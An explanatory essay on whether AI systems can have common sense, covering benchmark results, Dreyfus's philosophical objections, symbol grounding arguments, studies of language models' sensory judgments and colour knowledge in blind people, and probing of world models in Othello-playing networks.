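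A tie with people on trick questions is stronger evidence of common sense in the models than a tie on most tests, because the selection of questions favoured people. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* explains that the makers meant the questions to be hard for the models of the time and easy for people. But developers know about the benchmark, and some of its questions are public. A new model that says Beth's pan contains no whole ice cubes may have worked this out, or it may have been trained on the question.

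### A question about pizza

Suppose John is not hungry, and the fridge has some pasta in it. Mary says, "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven." Is there pizza in the oven, based on what Mary says?

The question comes from Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*. They count "yes" as the right answer because the pizza is in the oven whether or not John is hungry, and Mary mentions it only because a hungry person would want to know. They contrast this with a promise that Paul will get 50 euros if he mows the lawn. If Paul has not mowed it, the expected answer is that he did not get the money. The two sentences have the same form, but people interpret them differently because they know that payment usually depends on doing the work.

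The team gave such questions in four languages to 313 people and, in October and November 2025, to 25 models. Several of the strongest models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly applied textbook logic to both kinds of sentence. In textbook logic, nothing follows about the second half of an "if" sentence when the first half is false. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected answer to only one of the 36 questions like the one about pizza, and to four of the 36 like the one about the lawn. Llama 3.3, an older model, made the opposite mistake. It read nearly every "if" as "only if", so it gave the expected answer to 35 of the lawn questions but only six of the pizza questions.

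People did not do very well on the pizza questions either, giving the expected answer 57% of the time, compared with more than 88% for the lawn questions. The reply that Mary's remark doesn't settle the matter is pedantic, but hard to call wrong, and the words "based on what Mary says" make the question sound like part of an exam. The lawn questions are better evidence of a real difference between people and models, because people largely agreed on the answers and strong models still gave different ones.

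OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have replaced the models in this study. Morosi and colleagues did not test the successors, so their results cannot show whether the best models of late 2026 would still get the pizza question wrong.

### When people disagree

The pizza question is one of many that divide people. Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts of the University of Pennsylvania studied how much common sense people share, using the collection of statements that Nguyen and colleagues later used to test language models. In 2024 they proposed scoring each person on how often they agree with the majority about a statement and how often they correctly predict what the majority thinks. The score is the square root of the product of these two rates. Someone who agrees with the majority on 40 of 50 statements and correctly predicts its view on 32 scores √(0.80 × 0.64), or about 72%.

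The second part matters because common sense includes knowing what other people take for granted. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *How "Common" is Common Sense?*, people estimate others' views on technical statements almost perfectly on average, but consistently overestimate how many people share beliefs about religion.

Whiting and Watts also looked for sets of statements that everyone in a group accepted, and found that large groups shared only small sets. Whiting told Knowledge at Wharton that each person's idea of common sense "may be uniquely their own". That goes too far, because people agreed much more about literal statements than about figures of speech.

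Nguyen and colleagues scored each language model as if it were another person taking the survey, rather than against a single expert's answers. Most models scored below the median person. The large commercial models did no better than the smaller open ones, and often did worse. The first version of the paper appeared in May 2025, so the results do not cover the models of 2026.

This method avoids the problem of a biased answer key, but it rewards agreement with the crowd. If most people accept a false saying, a model that correctly rejects it loses points. The model may still earn points for predicting that others will accept the saying, which is probably the more useful ability for an assistant that has to deal with people.

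### Getting it right every time

Two models with the same average score can fail in very different ways. Suppose both score 90%. One always answers the same 90% of the questions correctly and always fails the rest. The other can answer every question but gets each one wrong one time in ten. Users can learn which questions to avoid asking the first model, but they can't predict when the second will make a mistake.

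*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is an attempt to measure common sense directly. The benchmark, which Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026, has 544 easy questions in 136 groups of four, each made up of one question and three close variations. In one picture, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Several current models fail these two questions.

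The top five of the 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Given four tries, they solved at least one question in every group. But when the researchers required consistent success across repeated tries and variations, their average fell to 85.8%. The best of them reached 92.4%; *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra. For the least consistent of the 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently was 80 percentage points.

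The exam concentrates on known weak spots, because the researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got it wrong at least once in four tries. The best models' failure rate of about one in seven therefore doesn't apply to the simple tasks people give them. The exam also has less to do with common sense than its publicity suggests. Only 16 of the 544 questions are in the category for common sense and everyday physics, and 73% of the wrong answers came from tasks that depend on seeing. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

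A small error rate matters when a machine has to make many decisions in a row. Suppose a household assistant makes 20 simple judgments a day and gets each one right 97% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of a day without any is 0.97<sup>20</sup>, or about 54%. At 99.9% per judgment, it would be 98%. Real mistakes tend to cluster on particular kinds of task, which would make days without mistakes more common but the bad days worse. Trying again helps if someone can tell which answer is right. A person counting coffee mugs in a picture can check the answer, but a robot waiter working alone may pour the wrong wine before anyone notices the mistake.

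## Why might a mind need to be formed by living in the world?

Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who compared AI research to alchemy, thought that computers lacked common sense because they have no body, childhood or cultural practice. He took the idea from Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, philosophers who started from how people deal with things in daily life rather than how science describes them. His argument explains very well why hand-written rules failed. He and his brother Stuart extended it to neural networks, where it gives a reason to expect trouble but does not show that common sense is impossible for a computer.

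### Four assumptions about minds

In *What Computers Can't Do*, his book of 1972, Dreyfus wrote that AI researchers relied on four assumptions they had never justified.

The *biological* assumption is that the brain works like a digital computer, with nerve cells as on/off switches. Dreyfus objected that much in the brain seems to depend on quantities that vary continuously, such as the timing of signals. Turing had already answered a version of this objection in 1950. He compared the brain to a differential analyser, a calculating machine with continuously moving parts. A digital computer could not predict exactly what the analyser would answer when asked for π, but it could give the right sort of answer by choosing among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities. A digital computer might therefore be able to imitate the brain even if the brain works very differently.

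The *psychological* assumption is that people think by manipulating symbols according to formal rules. A formal rule depends only on the shape of a symbol, so a program can process the word "dog" without knowing anything about dogs. Brey (2001) explains in *Hubert Dreyfus* that some researchers, including Minsky, did not claim that their programs worked as people do. They still needed the *epistemological* assumption, that formal rules can express everything people understand, whatever the context. If that is true, a program could behave intelligently even if people do so in some other way.

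The *ontological* assumption, that the world consists of separate, independent elements, often lies behind both. Dreyfus drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who asked what the simple parts of a chair are. For someone repairing the chair, they are the legs, seat and back, while for a chemist they are molecules. Dreyfus and Dreyfus argue that a programmer who looks for parts that aren't tied to any particular purpose throws away the organization that makes the parts useful.

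Dreyfus's case against the epistemological assumption is strong if the rules are ones people could write down and follow. Turing called these "rules of conduct" and agreed that nobody could write enough of them. For example, a driver stops at a red light and goes at a green one, but a faulty light may show both. Turing distinguished these rules from "laws of behaviour", such as that a man will squeak if you pinch him. Even if a driver has no complete set of rules of conduct, laws of behaviour may still govern everything the driver does, and a computer could in theory calculate from those laws. Dreyfus replied, perhaps correctly, that simulating a brain in such physical detail would take far too much computation, but that is an objection about the size of the task rather than whether it is possible in principle.

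### Know-how and the everyday world

Heidegger's best-known example is a hammer. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, objects that a programmer who records a hammer's function as hammering leaves out how hammers go with nails and other equipment, what people build with them, and the skill it takes to use one. A carpenter at work hardly notices the hammer and does not consult facts about it. Likewise, someone leaving a room usually just goes out the door, without first identifying it, recalling that doors are for going through, and deciding to use it. Dreyfus says that the situation *solicits* the action, meaning that it draws the person into acting without these steps.

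Merleau-Ponty added an account of learning. Suppose someone moves to a new city and gets around with a map. A year later, they may not be able to state many more facts about the streets, but the streets look different to them. One looks like the way home, and another like a place to get stuck behind a bus. Each trip changes how the city looks, which changes what the person does on the next trip. Merleau-Ponty called this loop the *intentional arc*. If he was right, experience makes the street that matters stand out, rather than leaving people with a store of facts that they must search for the relevant one.

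The Dreyfus brothers suggest that common sense may be mostly know-how, by which they mean knowing what to do in a vast number of special cases. A child who plays with water, sand and syrup every day for several years learns how each behaves and how to handle it. The child doesn't need a theory of liquids, and perhaps no such theory exists. Fjelland (2020), in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized*, repeats an example from the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. Cyclists stay up by steering towards the side they are falling to, so they follow a series of slight curves. For a given tilt, the curvature is inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so doubling the speed makes the curve a quarter as sharp. Hardly any cyclists know this, and knowing it would not help them ride.

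Following Heidegger, the brothers also distinguish a *universe*, which is a set of connected facts, from a *world*, which is an organized body of objects, purposes, skills and practices. A complete physical record of an evening at the theatre would include a loud bang and a man falling down. Whether somebody should call an ambulance depends on what a play is and what the people in the building are there to do. To work that out, a machine would need to understand the world of the theatre as well as the facts in the record.

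Heidegger's teacher, Edmund Husserl, thought this everyday background was just a very complicated system of beliefs, which a philosopher could in principle write out in full. He spent about twenty-five years trying to spell out how people represent everyday objects. To describe even a single type of object, he kept having to describe more of what people know about everything else, and at seventy-five he called the work an "infinite task". The Dreyfus brothers thought Minsky had unknowingly started the same task with his frames.

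The experiences of Husserl and the Cyc project are good evidence that people cannot write down their know-how, but not that a machine cannot have any. Fjelland accepts that AlphaGo acquired the kind of knowledge that expert Go players can describe only by saying that a position has "good shape". Dreyfus and Dreyfus themselves explained how this can happen. In a simple network, an observer can label each unit as a detector for whichever inputs activate it. But if the network then learns one more association, some of the labels may stop fitting, so they were never a theory of the subject, even though the network could do the task. A computer can therefore have a skill that nobody, including its programmers, can put into rules, and Dreyfus and Dreyfus needed a separate argument to show that networks might lack common sense too.

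### What counts as the same kind of case?

Their 1988 argument is about generalizing. Someone who trains a network on examples wants it to treat new cases of the same kind in the same way, but there can be more than one reasonable view of what counts as the same kind. For example, the sequence 1, 2, 4 could reasonably continue with 8, if each number is double the one before, or with 7, if the steps between numbers are 1, 2 and 3.

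A few more examples will rule out one of these rules, but more than one rule will still fit. Most people would continue the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 with 32, by doubling, but 31 also follows from a rule. If every pair of points marked on a circle is joined by a straight line, the largest number of pieces the lines can cut the disc into is 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 for one to five points, and 31 for six. A network that answered 31 would still have generalized, but by a different rule. Anyone who calls that a mistake is relying on a sense, which most people share, of what is simple and natural.

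The same thing can happen with pictures. Fjelland describes a network that was trained to tell wolves from huskies but detected snow instead, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. The researchers had chosen the pictures to produce this result, because they wanted to see whether people would notice, though Fjelland presents it as a surprise. It still illustrates the problem well, because "pictures with snow" is a good kind and nothing in the examples showed that it was the wrong one.

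Designers in the 1980s dealt with this by building networks that could learn only generalizations from a family the designers had approved beforehand. The brothers thought this was acceptable for toy problems. But in real life, much of human intelligence consists of generalizing in ways that suit the situation, and a designer who fixes the options has already done part of this for the network. They suggested that a network able to do it for itself might need to share our needs, desires and emotions, learn goals from a culture, and have a humanlike body that can move as ours does and get hurt.

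The argument has six steps:

1. A machine with common sense has to generalize, treating new cases as the same kind as earlier ones.
2. Examples alone do not settle which cases are the same kind.
3. If the designer settles it in advance, the machine will lack common sense in situations the designer did not plan for.
4. The machine must therefore acquire a human sense of similarity from its own experience.
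5. People's sense of similarity comes from their needs, emotions, bodies and culture.
6. Only a machine with needs, emotions, a body and a culture like ours could acquire it.

Few people dispute that common sense requires generalizing, since no two trips to the airport are quite alike. In 1996 David Wolpert proved that no learning method does better than any other when results are averaged over every way the unseen cases could turn out. A method that works in practice must therefore favour some generalizations over others before it sees any data. The same is true of children, which counts against Turing's guess that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets. The babies in the experiments Gunning describes seem to expect objects to behave in certain ways from very early on.

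The third step was reasonable for the small networks of 1988, but is doubtful now. The designers of a language model choose a general-purpose structure and a training goal. Neither specifies that a taxi is much like a bus for someone who has to catch a plane, but very unlike one for someone with only two pounds. The structure does favour some generalizations, as Wolpert's result requires, but it doesn't contain a list of approved responses. Evolution has also shaped the human brain so that there are presumably generalizations no child will ever make, yet nobody concludes from this that the child's common sense belongs to evolution.

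### Being formed by other people's records

The fourth step assumes that a machine's sense of similarity must come either from its designer or from a life of its own. Language models have a third source in their training text, which records how an enormous number of people sorted things, compared them, and decided what mattered. For example, one person writes that they took a taxi because the bus was late, and another that they walked because they had no change. No designer had to specify any of this, and the model did not have to experience it. Companies then have people rate the model's answers, which gives it further information about what people find appropriate. A model trained this way has been formed by the human world, though indirectly.

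Dreyfus's defenders can answer that records contain what people bother to say. If Heidegger was right, skilled people do not notice most of what they rely on, so they will not write it down.

But stories still conform to facts that their writers leave out. Few authors state that people cannot drive home in a car they left at the office, but characters who leave their car there take the train or go back for it. A network that predicts text can learn this regularity even if no sentence states it. Only experiments can settle how much know-how it can learn this way.

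The early results seemed to support the brothers. When GPT-3 made its mistake about the fruit juice, it apparently treated a story about a drink as a story about poison, the sort of bad generalization they had warned about. But later language models, which also lack human bodies and childhoods, have matched people on SimpleBench's trick questions. The brothers' defenders can still point to the models' uneven performance on very easy questions. A sense of similarity learned from records might well work in familiar cases and fail without warning in others, and each new generation of models tests that prediction.

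### Could a machine have a childhood?

The fifth step, that our sense of similarity comes from our needs, bodies and culture, is plausible for many ideas. A tree stump and an armchair are both seats to creatures that get tired and can bend at the hips and knees. A drop of two metres and a drop of ten differ in kind for someone whose bones can break. But it is much less obvious how having a body helps someone judge that an employee's date of hire should come after their date of birth.

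Human bodies also differ more than the argument suggests. Turing cited Helen Keller, the American writer, who lost her sight and hearing before she was two. He thought her case showed that eyes and legs are not essential to education, so long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. This is a good reply to anyone who says a mind needs a particular sense, but it is weaker against Dreyfus, because Keller could touch, move, get hungry and hurt herself, and she lived in a family. She grasped what words were for when her teacher spelled "water" into one of her hands while water from a pump ran over the other.

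Turing had considered something close to Dreyfus's requirement. In 1948 he described a machine with television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers and wheels that would roam the countryside and find things out for itself. It would still, he admitted, have no contact with food, sex, sport and much else that interests people. He thought building such a machine was probably the sure way to produce a thinking machine but too slow and impractical, so he proposed beginning with a "brain" that had almost no body and could learn games, languages and mathematics.

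In 1950 Turing guessed that a program for an adult mind might need a billion digits, and he wrote about a thousand a day. At that rate, sixty people would take some fifty years to write it directly, if they never threw anything away. He therefore suggested writing a simpler program, like the mind of a child, and educating it. The builder would try one child machine, see how well it learned, and change it, much as evolution does but faster. Rewards and punishments would help, but they carry very little information. A pupil who had to learn a poem by guessing, with a blow for each wrong guess, would take many blows before learning it. So the teacher would also need a language for instructing the machine.

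Turing and Dreyfus agreed that an adult mind is the product of its starting state, its education and its other experience. This made Dreyfus doubt that computers could have minds, but Turing thought they could be given minds in the same way.

A defender of Dreyfus can say that an education is not enough if nothing matters to the pupil. Turing wrote that his rewards and punishments did not presuppose any feelings. A child who touches a hot stove feels pain, while a machine that makes a mistake receives a signal that makes it less likely to repeat the act. If a child could learn to see kitchens as places with dangers only through pain, the machine would never come to see them that way. But behaviour depends on the signal's effect, and nobody has shown that a signal without pain cannot have the same effect as one with it.

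The last step has another weakness, which also affects the popular form of the argument. Even if every mind so far has been formed by living in the world, that does not show that nobody can copy the result or reach it by another route. Penicillin came from a mould, but in 1957 a chemist made it without one. Developers routinely copy neural networks by loading the connection strengths of a trained network onto a second computer, which then has all the first one's skills without any training. If a robot ever acquired common sense by growing up in a family, its makers could quickly give the same common sense to many other robots that had not grown up in one.

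Defenders reply that this treats a skill as something inside the head. On Merleau-Ponty's account, an experienced resident's knowledge of the city depends partly on the city, so copying only the brain would leave out some of that knowledge. This is a fair point, and it may rule out a disembodied mind with a plumber's skills. But a copied robot could meet this requirement without having grown up, because its makers can supply a body and suitable surroundings.

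The brothers claimed to have proved little about networks. They wrote "perhaps" before listing what a network might have to share with us, and they judged that building one sufficiently like the brain "may be just too hard". That is a practical claim about what people in 1988 could foresee building.

### A brain model that runs on a computer

By 2007 some researchers had taken up Heidegger's ideas. Philip Agre and David Chapman wrote a program called Pengi, which played a video game where the player and some penguins kick blocks of ice at each other. Pengi kept track of roles, such as a block close enough to kick, instead of a list of numbered blocks with their positions. Whichever block filled the role triggered the kick. Heidegger held that people respond to what something is *for* before they think of it as an object, and Dreyfus thought Agre had understood this better than he himself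 had. But Pengi could not learn, and its programmers had decided beforehand everything that could be relevant in the game. Dreyfus made much the same complaint about Rodney Brooks's insect-like robots at MIT.

He had more hope for a theory from Walter Freeman, a neuroscientist at Berkeley. Freeman recorded electrical activity in the part of a rabbit's brain that processes smell. After a rabbit had learned that a smell mattered, sniffing it produced a characteristic pattern of activity across the whole area. The pattern depended on what the rabbit had learned, not just on the chemical. It changed if the smell stopped being followed by a reward, and when the rabbit learned a new smell, the patterns for the old ones changed too.

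Freeman explained this with *attractors*, which are states that a system tends to settle into, much as a marble rolling over a landscape with several hollows ends up in one of them wherever it starts. Each smell the rabbit has learned corresponds to a hollow, and a sniff starts the marble rolling. Learning a new smell reshapes the whole landscape, including the old hollows. What a smell means to the rabbit affects its response from the start, and the brain does not compare the smell with a list of stored descriptions. Dreyfus saw in this a physical basis for the intentional arc and a way for an animal to respond to what is relevant without searching for it.

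Freeman had expressed his theory in equations and run them on a digital computer. This is awkward for anyone who holds that computers cannot in principle do what brains do, because a computer could calculate the supposed alternative to computation. Dreyfus answered that such a program only describes how a brain works. A planet does not solve equations to stay in orbit, though an astronomer's computer solves them to predict where it will be. By the same reasoning, the rabbit's brain does not process the symbols in Freeman's program.

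This is right about rabbits and planets, and it matters a good deal to whether the program would feel anything. It matters less for common sense, which shows in what a system does. A simulated chess player can beat you at chess, even though a simulated storm makes nobody wet. Likewise, if Freeman's equations controlled a robot's arms, and the robot took the spoon out of the cup before pouring the tea, it would have made drinkable tea whether or not we called its program a description.

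Dreyfus's other objection, the stronger one for practical purposes, was that things would not matter to the simulated brain as they matter to people unless the programmers also gave it a detailed model of a body like ours, with its needs, pleasures, pains, ways of moving and cultural background. He thought there was no real chance anyone would do this. He may be right, but he was describing an enormous job, as he had when he discussed the physics of the brain in 1972.

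### Are computers outside the world?

Fjelland goes further, writing that human-like general intelligence is impossible for computers in principle because they "are not in the world". He concludes that Dreyfus's arguments still hold. He does not count AlphaGo's success as evidence against this view, because he thinks Go belongs to the idealized world of science and mathematics and not to the one people live in.

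Yet he writes only that computers will never acquire human-like intelligence *as long as* they do not grow up, belong to a culture and act in the world. To prove that such intelligence is impossible for computers in principle, he would have to show that no computer could ever do those things, for example by controlling a robot that lives with a family. He mostly argues that the computers of his day did not do them.

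Fjelland's most detailed argument is about cause and effect. Correlations have no direction. If smokers are more likely than other people to get lung cancer, people with lung cancer are also more likely than others to be smokers. A falling barometer goes with a coming storm, but no one can tell from the figures alone whether the barometer causes the storm. A person can find out by pushing the needle down and waiting to see if a storm follows. Fjelland concludes that answering causal questions requires being able to intervene in the world, and that computers cannot do this because they have no bodies.

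One of Fjelland's own examples counts against his argument. In London in the 1850s, the physician John Snow found 315 cholera deaths per 10,000 households supplied by a company that drew its water from a polluted part of the Thames, compared with 37 per 10,000 for another company's customers. He drew his conclusion about the companies by comparing records, without assigning households to either one. Fjelland adds that the epidemic ended after Snow sealed an infected pump, but the pump belonged to a separate local outbreak, which was already fading when the authorities removed the pump's handle. Most of what anyone knows about causes comes from other people's experiments and observations, and a machine can learn from reports of those too.

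Intervening doesn't require a human body either. John Stuart Mill's rule, which Fjelland quotes, is to compare two cases that differ in only one respect. An AI system that repairs software does this when it changes a single line, runs the program again, and checks whether the error is gone. Fjelland could reply that software, like Go, is an idealized world, but he would then need to explain why a computer that moves a robot's arm and records the result is still outside the real world.

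Fjelland also tested Mitsuku, a program that had won an annual prize for humanlike conversation five times, by asking whose hand he would be holding if he shook its hand. Mitsuku answered correctly but called the question dumb, and when he asked why, it changed the subject. Fjelland writes that any child could have explained, and that Mitsuku failed because computers are not in the world. A simpler explanation is that Mitsuku relied on replies people had written for it, and nobody had written a good one for that question. Today's language models can explain what is odd about the question, even though they are not in the world either.

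Fjelland's best example is a story from the writer Theodore Roszak. A skilled psychiatrist sees one patient after another. Some are suicidal, some have terrible nightmares, and some are sure that people are watching them and mean to hurt them. He does all he can, but they get worse. Then we learn that his office is in Buchenwald and his patients are prisoners in the concentration camp. Someone who did not know where the patients were could not explain their condition, however much they knew about brain chemistry.

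The story clearly shows how much understanding depends on the wider situation. But readers understand it as soon as they see the name of the camp, and almost none of them have been in one. Fjelland says we can understand such prisoners to some degree because we too are in the world. Having been afraid ourselves surely helps, but our knowledge of Buchenwald in particular comes from what other people wrote, said and filmed.

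## How much about the world can a network learn from text and video?

Readers can learn about Buchenwald from books because they already know what hunger, fences and fear are. A network trained only on text starts with no such knowledge, and some philosophers and linguists conclude that it can never learn what its words are about. Experiments since 2022 suggest that text holds more information about the world than one would expect from this argument. In 2025 a network trained on video matched people at noticing when objects behave impossibly in simple scenes, but on a harder test, where people made few mistakes, video networks scored close to chance.

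### The dictionary and the octopus

Grounding is the connection between words or symbols and the things they are about. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the *symbol grounding problem* by imagining someone who has to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads to more Chinese words, which lead to more definitions. Harnad compared this to a merry-go-round, according to *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015). A symbolic program has the same problem. Its programmers know that BANANA stands for a fruit, but inside the program the symbol is connected only to other symbols.

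*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains Harnad's solution of connecting a basic set of symbols to things through the senses and building the rest by combining them. Someone who has learned "horse" and "stripes" by looking can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes". The basic set may be quite small, since Harnad and several colleagues found in 2016 that about 1% of the words in a dictionary are enough to define all the others. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that his criticism was aimed only at symbolic AI, and that he wanted neural networks to help connect symbols to things. But a language model trained only on text lacks even the basic set. In *Language writ large*, Harnad still holds that such models have no grounding in the senses, and suggests that regularities in language at a large enough scale may explain why they do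 so well.

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Bender and Koller applied the objection to language models. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker uses it to convey, which is normally about something outside language. They argue that no amount of text can teach a system this relation, because text contains only the expressions.

In their story, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict how one speaker, B, will answer the other, A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks, the octopus can reply "Cool idea, great job!" without being found out. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks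 and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has no idea what a bear or a stick is, so it cannot help.

When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear question, it produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's language models produce sensible advice about bears, and about catapults. One reason is that their training text includes hunting manuals and park rangers' warnings, whereas the octopus only overheard two people chatting. Bender and Koller's prediction that more text would not be enough to produce such behaviour has held up badly. They had reasoned that people constantly say new things, so the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many replies.

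Bender and Koller's in-principle claim is harder to test. It covers only systems trained purely to predict text, and they say that a system could learn some meaning from text paired with pictures or other information. Companies now also train their models on images, people's ratings of answers, and the results of running programs. The claim therefore doesn't apply to most of these models, and their success doesn't refute it.

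Text may also contain more than bare expressions. Bender and Koller argue that a system trained on computer programs, without seeing one run, could not learn what programs do. They concede that collections of programs include tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs. They think a developer would have to equip the system to recognize these tests. But training a network to predict the expected outputs already rewards it for learning how the programs produce them.

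Another reply is that the relations between words partly mirror the relations between things. Suppose a network learns from text that orange lies between red and yellow, that purple lies between red and blue, and so on around the colour circle. It still could not pick out red in a photograph, because rotating the whole circle would leave every colour with the same neighbours. But a few labelled examples would fix the positions of all the other colours. This reverses the order of Harnad's solution, because the network learns the structure first and connects it to things afterwards.

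*Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that language models' lack of grounding does not by itself disqualify them as models of the mind. The useful question is whether their concepts differ measurably from those of people who have seen and touched things.

### What language contains about the senses

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues tested how much information about perception text contains by asking three GPT models to rate how similar pairs of colours, sounds or tastes are. The prompt described each pair in writing and included three examples of human ratings. The team averaged ten model ratings per pair and compared the averages with people's judgments.

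The best correlations were 0.92 for musical pitch, 0.89 for loudness and for colour, 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste, and 0.42 for the timbre of instruments, where 1 is perfect agreement. For consonants, the model agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, since two halves of the human ratings correlated at only 0.46. For pitch, the models rated notes an octave apart as more similar than notes slightly closer together, as Western listeners do.

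This does not show that text gave the models anything like hearing or sight. GPT-4 explained its pitch ratings in terms of octaves and frequency ratios, which it could have learned from books on music theory. The prompts gave colours as codes such as #FF0000, which represent the amounts of red, green and blue, so a model could have answered partly by comparing numbers.

A second experiment is harder to explain by arithmetic. Russian has separate everyday words for dark blue (*siniy*) and light blue (*goluboy*). When GPT-4 was given the same 330 colour codes in Russian, its main choice was *siniy* for 18 of them and *goluboy* for 33. Russian speakers mostly chose *siniy* for 29 and *goluboy* for 26. The codes were the same in both languages, so the model must have learned the division from how Russians write. It also made odd mistakes in English, where its main choice was "turquoise" for 46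 colours, while people mostly chose that word for only 15.

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and models rated about 4,442 words. The human ratings came from existing surveys, in which thousands of people rated words on 18 scales. Seven scales were fairly abstract, such as how pleasant or exciting the thing a word refers to is. Six measured how much people experience it through a particular sense, and five how much they experience it through actions of a particular body part, such as the hands or mouth. The team gave the same instructions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and Google's PaLM and Gemini.

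They then asked whether a model's ratings agreed with an individual person's as closely as another person's did. With four models and 18 scales, there were 72 comparisons:

| Type of scale | Comparisons with no sign that the model did worse | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

The title says that models don't recover the features tied to the senses and movement. That is true of three of the models but too strong for GPT-4, which had trained on images as well as text and improved most over GPT-3.5 on scales related to vision. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that images help. They may be right, but GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways. In Marjieh and colleagues' study, GPT-4 improved on the other models no more for colour than for pitch, which pictures should not help with.

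The weakness on movement fits Dreyfus's view that people seldom put their know-how into words. But a modest amount of extra training removes much of the gap. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of 2,358 English words. On a separate set of 1,572 words, the correlation between the model's pattern of word similarities and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72. A version trained on Dutch ratings reached 0.58 on the English words, and improved on movement even though the Dutch ratings covered only the senses.

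So the model already held enough related information to generalize from a few thousand examples. But those examples came from people with bodies, and training the model on questions and answers instead of ratings barely improved its ratings. It may have partly learned how people fill in this kind of survey. Knowing that people kick a football with their feet also doesn't give a model the ability to kick one.

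### What people born blind know about colour

People born blind can learn about colour only from what others tell them, so studying them can show how far language can replace a sense. People usually credit the philosopher John Locke with the idea that a blind person could memorize that marigolds are yellow but would miss any deeper understanding of colour. The National Eye Institute (2021) describes research at Johns Hopkins University that contradicts this. Blind participants, like sighted ones, judged that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and gave similar reasons. They expected the same of two stop signs, but not of two cars.

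Blind participants could also make such inferences about objects they had never heard of, if they knew what kind of thing each one was. Barratt, writing for the British Psychological Society, says this knowledge almost certainly comes from language. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to give the standard colour of a banana or a stop sign. They did better on understanding than on isolated facts, which is nearly the opposite of what Locke thought.

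Blind people still know less than sighted people about how some things look. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind from an early age also tend to feel that red is heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* cites a study in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants are larger than cows, but only the sighted judged bears to be larger than cows. In another study, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour to sort them into groups, an example of knowing a fact without treating it as relevant.

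Blind people's knowledge of the visible world is good evidence that language can convey much of what one sense provides. It is weaker evidence about networks trained only on text, because blind people can touch, hear and move, and they learned to speak among people who pointed things out to them in ways that didn't depend on sight.

### Looking inside a network for a world model

A world model is a system's internal representation of how its surroundings work, which it uses to predict what will happen. It is hard to tell from a network's answers whether it has one, so researchers train small networks on records of a simple world they know completely, then examine the networks' internals.

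In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The training data consisted only of lists of moves, such as E3 or C5, from 20 million games played at random. It did not include the rules or a description of the board. After training, the network's top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorizing the games does not explain this result, because a network trained without any games beginning with C5, one of the four possible openings, still made illegal choices only 0.02% of the time.

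The team then trained a second small network, called a *probe*, to predict from the first network's internal numbers whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe got 1.7% of squares wrong. Because a probe might learn to compute the board itself, the team also trained probes on an untrained Othello network, where the error was about 26%. Most of the information must therefore have come from the first network's training.

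A probe can show that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. So Li and colleagues changed the network's internal numbers until the probe's output indicated that one disc had switched colour. The network's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the reasoning with an analogy in which a crow outside your window listens to your games and begins to call out legal moves. You look outside and find two kinds of seed laid out in a grid that matches your board. You would naturally conclude that the crow uses the seeds to track the game, and you could check by swapping a seed and listening to its next call.

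A follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), found that the network stores each disc as "mine" or "yours", depending on whose turn it is, rather than as black or white. This explained why simpler probes looking for black and white had failed. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the work with seven language models and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy.

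Legal moves alone would have been poor evidence. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows why, using a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, played until the grid is full. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

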